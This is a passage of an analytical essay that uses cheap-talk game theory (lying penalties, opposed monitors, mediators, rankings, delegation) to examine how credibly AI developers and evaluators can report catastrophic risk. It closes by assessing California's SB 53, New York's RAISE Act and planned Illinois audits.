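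The audience's loss is only 0.0007. The monitor loses 0.0102, including the penalty for its lies, compared with 0.0184 when it could lie without penalty. An alarmist monitor should therefore welcome a penalty of this size. The penalty also lets more biased monitors communicate. When k is 0.25, the monitor can convey something as long as its bias is below 0.50, compared with a limit of 0.25 under cheap talk. As k shrinks towards zero, the exact reports disappear and the broad levels of cheap talk return.

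Gullible listeners can discourage exaggeration in the same way as a fine. A monitor with a small bias doesn't want anyone to react far too strongly, so it hesitates to exaggerate if some listeners may take its figure literally. A one-in-five chance that the audience is gullible discourages exaggeration about as much as a fine with k = 0.25.

The paper shows that being vague doesn't help a strongly biased speaker avoid the penalty if the audience reads every range at the end the speaker would like least. For a developer that wants to reassure, that is the most serious end. Someone who read Anthropic's "less than a factor of two" this way would have guessed just below two, which was the company's private estimate.

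The penalty can be imposed only if somebody can later establish the truth. An auditor can do that for a count of test results, but nobody can at present for a judgement that the danger is 0.65 and not 0.60. The audience also has to know roughly how severe the penalty is. If it thinks k is 0.25 when the monitor faces no penalty, it will subtract too little from the announced level.

### A second monitor

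Suppose an alarmist with a bias of 0.05 and a reassuring monitor with a bias of −0.05 both know the state and speak at the same time. The alarmist announces only whether the state is below 0.267, and the reassuring monitor announces only whether it is above 0.733. The audience reacts at 0.133 if the alarmist gives the all-clear, at 0.867 if the reassuring monitor raises the alarm, and at 0.500 if neither does.

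Both cutoffs hold because at 0.267 the alarmist wants a reaction of 0.317, midway between 0.133 and 0.500, and at 0.733 the reassuring monitor wants 0.683, midway between 0.500 and 0.867. If the two contradict each other, the audience reacts at 0.500, so neither has a reason to provoke a contradiction. The audience's loss is 0.0116, compared with 0.0159 when one monitor uses three levels. The loss is lower because each monitor now reports only the kind of news it would rather not give.

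Two alarmists can't achieve this. Whichever of them draws a cutoff, the level above it must be 0.2 wider than the level below, so there is still room for only three levels. If the second alarmist had a bias of 0.10, the level above each of its cutoffs would have to be 0.4 wider than the level below, and the audience would gain nothing by letting it draw any of them. Krishna and Morgan proved a general version of this in *A Model of Expertise* (2001): when two fully informed experts speak one after the other, the second never helps if both lean the same way and always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Agreement between two campaign groups, or between two developers that both fear regulation, adds little, though it may sound like confirmation.

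If two alarmists report at the same time and neither can be mistaken, the audience could get exact reports by announcing that it will follow the lower of their two figures. Neither could then raise the reaction on its own, so both might as well tell the truth. But Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, finds that exact reporting on a single scale does not survive even a tiny chance that one of the experts is mistaken. If two equally reliable monitors disagree, the audience has no reason to think the lower figure is right, so it would react halfway between them. A monitor that saw 0.60 could then report 0.70 while the other reported 0.60, and get the 0.65 it wanted.

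Battaglini is much more optimistic when the experts know about two kinds of danger. Suppose a campaign group wants equally stronger reactions to cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a security company wants attention moved from biological weapons to cyberattacks, with no change in the total. The audience can ask the campaign group about the difference between the two dangers and the security company about their total, because neither has a reason to distort that answer.

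- The group reports the difference between the two dangers. Misstating it would bring one reaction closer to what the group wants and push the other further away, which leaves the group worse off.
- The company reports the sum of the two dangers. Misstating it would hurt the company in the same way.

If the sum is 1.00 and cyberattacks are the greater danger by 0.20, the audience can work out that the states are 0.60 and 0.40. The size of the biases doesn't matter. The 2002 version, also called *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, stresses that the result depends on how each expert's preferences behave around the audience's preferred outcome, not on how close the expert's own preferred outcome is to it. This equilibrium also holds if there is a small chance of mistakes.

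Battaglini's result fails if both monitors lean in the same direction, for example because both want alarm raised equally about everything. Each monitor must also know the full truth about the question it answers, and the two must not coordinate their answers. Battaglini lets each state take any value, however large, so the result may not fully apply to a scale with a top and a bottom. But it does suggest that a government hearing from several interested parties should ask each of them mainly about comparisons that don't involve its interests, even if those parties would prefer to talk about something else.

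### Noise and mediators

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that an audience can learn more when some messages get lost. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which the speaker's only messenger is a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The speaker sends it in only one of two states. If the pigeon arrives, the listener knows the state. If it doesn't, the listener can't tell whether the speaker kept silent or the pigeon got lost, and so reacts less sharply to silence. This makes the speaker willing to keep silent in the other state. With a reliable pigeon, the speaker would not communicate honestly at all.

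In the worked case, noise helps when the state is low. An alarmist monitor that sees a state of 0 wants a reaction of 0.05, but an audience that believed it would hardly react. If a few messages about serious states turned into "lowest level" by accident, the audience would treat that level with a little more caution, and the monitor would be more willing to use it.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, work out the best that any neutral mediator can do. The monitor reports to the mediator, who makes a recommendation that the audience is free to ignore. With equally likely states, squared losses and a bias b of at most one half, the audience's loss can't fall below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0158 in the worked case. A mediator can achieve this minimum as follows.

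1. The monitor tells the mediator the exact state.
2. The mediator sorts it into one of four levels, with cutoffs at 0.014, 0.143 and 0.471, and usually passes on the level.
3. About once in 700 times, whatever the state, the mediator passes on the lowest level instead.

Because of these deliberate errors, the audience's reaction to the lowest level is 0.05 instead of 0.007, and 0.05 is the reaction the monitor wants when the state is 0. This makes a fourth level possible, but it reduces the audience's loss by only 0.6%. A public body would also have to be willing to announce the lowest level during a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how it could keep anyone's trust after doing so once.

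Mediation helps more when the bias is larger. With a bias of 0.25, cheap talk fails, but a mediator can reduce the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0625 by using two levels, with a cutoff at 0.167, and replacing a tenth of the messages with the lower one. With a bias of 0.50 or more, however, no mediator can help.

Goltsman and colleagues also show that a mediator is unnecessary when the bias is 0.125 or less, because two rounds of ordinary conversation do just as well. The monitor first says whether the state is above some threshold, while both sides take part in a lottery that neither can control. If the state is below the threshold, the monitor then gives more detail, but if it is above, the lottery determines whether the monitor does so. This uncertainty serves the same purpose as the mediator's errors.

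A mediator who only passes on or shortens what the monitor says adds nothing, because the monitor could have shortened it without help. If a trusted institute only collected developers' risk assessments and published a summary, its neutrality would not make the assessments more credible. To do that, the institute would have to run its own tests or compare reports from developers with different interests.

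### Ranking risks instead of grading each

A professor may be so keen to praise students that employers don't believe a letter about any one of them. But the professor can often rank them credibly, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) explain in *Comparative cheap talk*. Moving one student up means moving another down, so a ranking can't exaggerate everyone's merits. The ranking can be credible if the professor and employers agree that better students deserve better jobs, even if they disagree strongly about how good those jobs should be.

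The same applies to a monitor that knows about several kinds of danger. Suppose there are three, and the seriousness of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The audience reacts to the least serious at 0.25, to the next at 0.50 and to the most serious at 0.75. With N dangers, the audience's average loss on each is 1/(6(N + 1)).

| Dangers ranked | Audience's loss on each |
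|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0556 |
| 3 | 0.0417 |
| 10 | 0.0152 |
| 50 | 0.0033 |

With ten dangers, a ranking is slightly better than separate three-level ratings from a monitor with a bias of 0.05. The loss from ranking does not depend on the bias, so even a campaign group that always wants more alarm could produce a believable ranking, because it gains nothing by misplacing any of the dangers. Sorting the dangers into a few groups, such as the three most serious and the rest, is also credible. This looks much like an ordinary alert scale, but here a "high" rating is believable because the monitor had to rate something else "low".

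Investors can stop believing a ranking when the monitor has a favourite. If an analyst earns more for promoting one stock, investors will doubt that stock's place in the ranking. They may also doubt the ranking if everyone already expects one stock to do well, because the analyst may gain more by promoting another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that small asymmetries between issues don't make a ranking unbelievable, but larger ones often do. They add that if a monitor covers enough unrelated issues, some of them must be similar enough to rank believably.

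For AI, the more serious weakness of rankings is that they don't show when dangers grow together, as many do when models become more capable. A ranking can show that cyberattacks are more pressing than biological weapons, but the order would stay the same if both dangers doubled. Rankings would therefore be more useful for dividing a fixed safety budget than for deciding how large it should be. An evaluator could also rank the safety practices of ten developers, as long as the public didn't suspect it of favouring one of them.

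### Handing over the decision

If the audience can't get exact information from the monitor, it may do better to let the monitor choose the reaction. In the worked case, the monitor would always choose a reaction 0.05 above the state, and the audience's loss would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of its loss with three levels. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Dessein proved in 2002 that when states are equally likely and losses are squared, the audience should prefer handing over the decision whenever cheap talk can convey any information. The audience gives up some control but makes full use of what the monitor knows.

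Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best arrangement of this kind caps the monitor's choice of reaction at 1 − b, here 0.95. In states above 0.90 the monitor would prefer a stronger reaction, but the cap holds it to 0.95, the average of those states. This slightly reduces the audience's loss, to 0.0023. For a reassuring monitor, the cap becomes a floor, so a developer could choose its own safeguards as long as they were no weaker than 0.05.

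Pulling the monitor's choices closer to what the audience wants in milder states too would lead the monitor to report a higher state to get a stronger reaction. The only way to discourage this is to make the outcome of higher reports less predictable, and Goltsman and colleagues show that the audience loses more from this than it gains.

Handing the decision to the monitor works only if the audience can't take it back. When the monitor chooses 0.65, the audience can work out that the state is 0.60, and would then rather react at 0.60. If it can overrule the monitor, the monitor's choice becomes just another message, and announcements are again believable only at three levels. A legislature can come close to handing over a decision by passing a law that gives an agency power over safeguards. Investors and the general public can't do this, because nobody can commit them all to react as a monitor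 wishes.

The bias also has to be small. If it is above about 0.29, an audience that hands over the decision without a cap is worse off than one that ignores the monitor. A campaign group that always wanted the strongest reaction would choose it if given the decision. Penalties for lying can make even a small handover unattractive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* proves that if k is at least 0.25 and the bias is below 0.1875, listening is better than handing over the decision.

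A second expert is more useful under delegation than in cheap talk. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a delegator can benefit from a second expert who is as biased as the first, or more so, and prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. So before choosing a second adviser, a government should decide whether it will follow the advice or only consider it.

### How the remedies compare

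The table compares the remedies at biases of 0.05 and 0.25.

| Arrangement | Audience's loss, bias 0.05 | Audience's loss, bias 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Ranking of three unrelated dangers | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |
| Cheap talk | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| Best mediator | 0.0158 | 0.0625 |
| Two opposed monitors, one yes-or-no statement each | 0.0116 | 0.0833 |
| Outside check of whether the state is above 0.50 | 0.0077 | 0.0208 |
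| Handing over the decision | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Handing over the decision with a cap | 0.0023 | 0.0417 |
| Penalty for lying, k = 0.25 | 0.0007 | 0.0317 |
| Full proof | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of the remedies changes with the bias. Handing over the decision does very well at a bias of 0.05, but at 0.25 its loss is three times that of a single outside check. Since nobody has measured the bias of any real monitor, a designer should give weight to remedies that don't depend on it. The outside check keeps the loss at or below 0.0208 however biased the monitor is, even if everything else the monitor says is worthless. Penalties do well in both columns, but the table assumes an enforceable penalty for any false claim about the danger, which is far more than any existing law provides.

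### What the existing rules do

Recent American state laws regulate what AI developers disclose about catastrophic risk but don't set a common scale for it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a penalty for lying. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. Each violation by one of these larger developers can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

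The ban covers both exaggerating and playing down danger, so it doesn't matter which of the two the audience suspects. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If experts could reasonably put the danger at either 0.60 or 0.65, a developer can choose whichever suits it. The word "materially" also leaves small exaggerations unpunished. The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, although the damage to its reputation might hurt more. The ban should therefore make people readier to believe figures that an investigator could check, such as test scores, and to believe that a developer is not telling an outright lie about danger, but it can't do much to make finer judgements believable.

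SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. This deals with part of Dye's problem, because such a developer can't plausibly claim it never looked. It may still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that the evidence exists, so they can treat a gap with suspicion.

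New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. These duties resemble checkable evidence because a developer that reports nothing is in effect claiming that it has had no incident, and it risks a fine if that is untrue. But the developer is usually the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident. A model can also become much more dangerous without causing any incident, and early warnings matter most during that period.

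Both states leave developers to write their own frameworks, including the cutoffs at which safeguards apply. In the theory's terms, the public has handed over that decision without setting a floor. The case for a legal minimum is stronger when people suspect a larger bias. If developers' bias is small, a floor would reduce the audience's loss only from 0.0025 to 0.0023. With a reassuring bias of 0.25, it would reduce the loss by a third, from 0.0625 to 0.0417.

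Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran the tests in its framework and published all the results would remove the doubt that Dye's speaker relies on. An auditor who could also repeat some of the tests would provide something like the outside check at 0.50. Neither would settle how seriously the public should take the results. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the public may suspect the auditors of the same bias toward reassurance, and a second monitor with the same bias adds little.

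Outside testing before release is closer to full proof, but it is mostly voluntary, and the developer decides what testers see and may publish. Readers may then have to take the tester's conclusion on trust, as with METR's work at Anthropic. Those who suspect evaluators of alarmism will believe the tester's reassurances more than its warnings, so a tester that wants both to be believed equally needs the right to publish the evidence behind its warnings.
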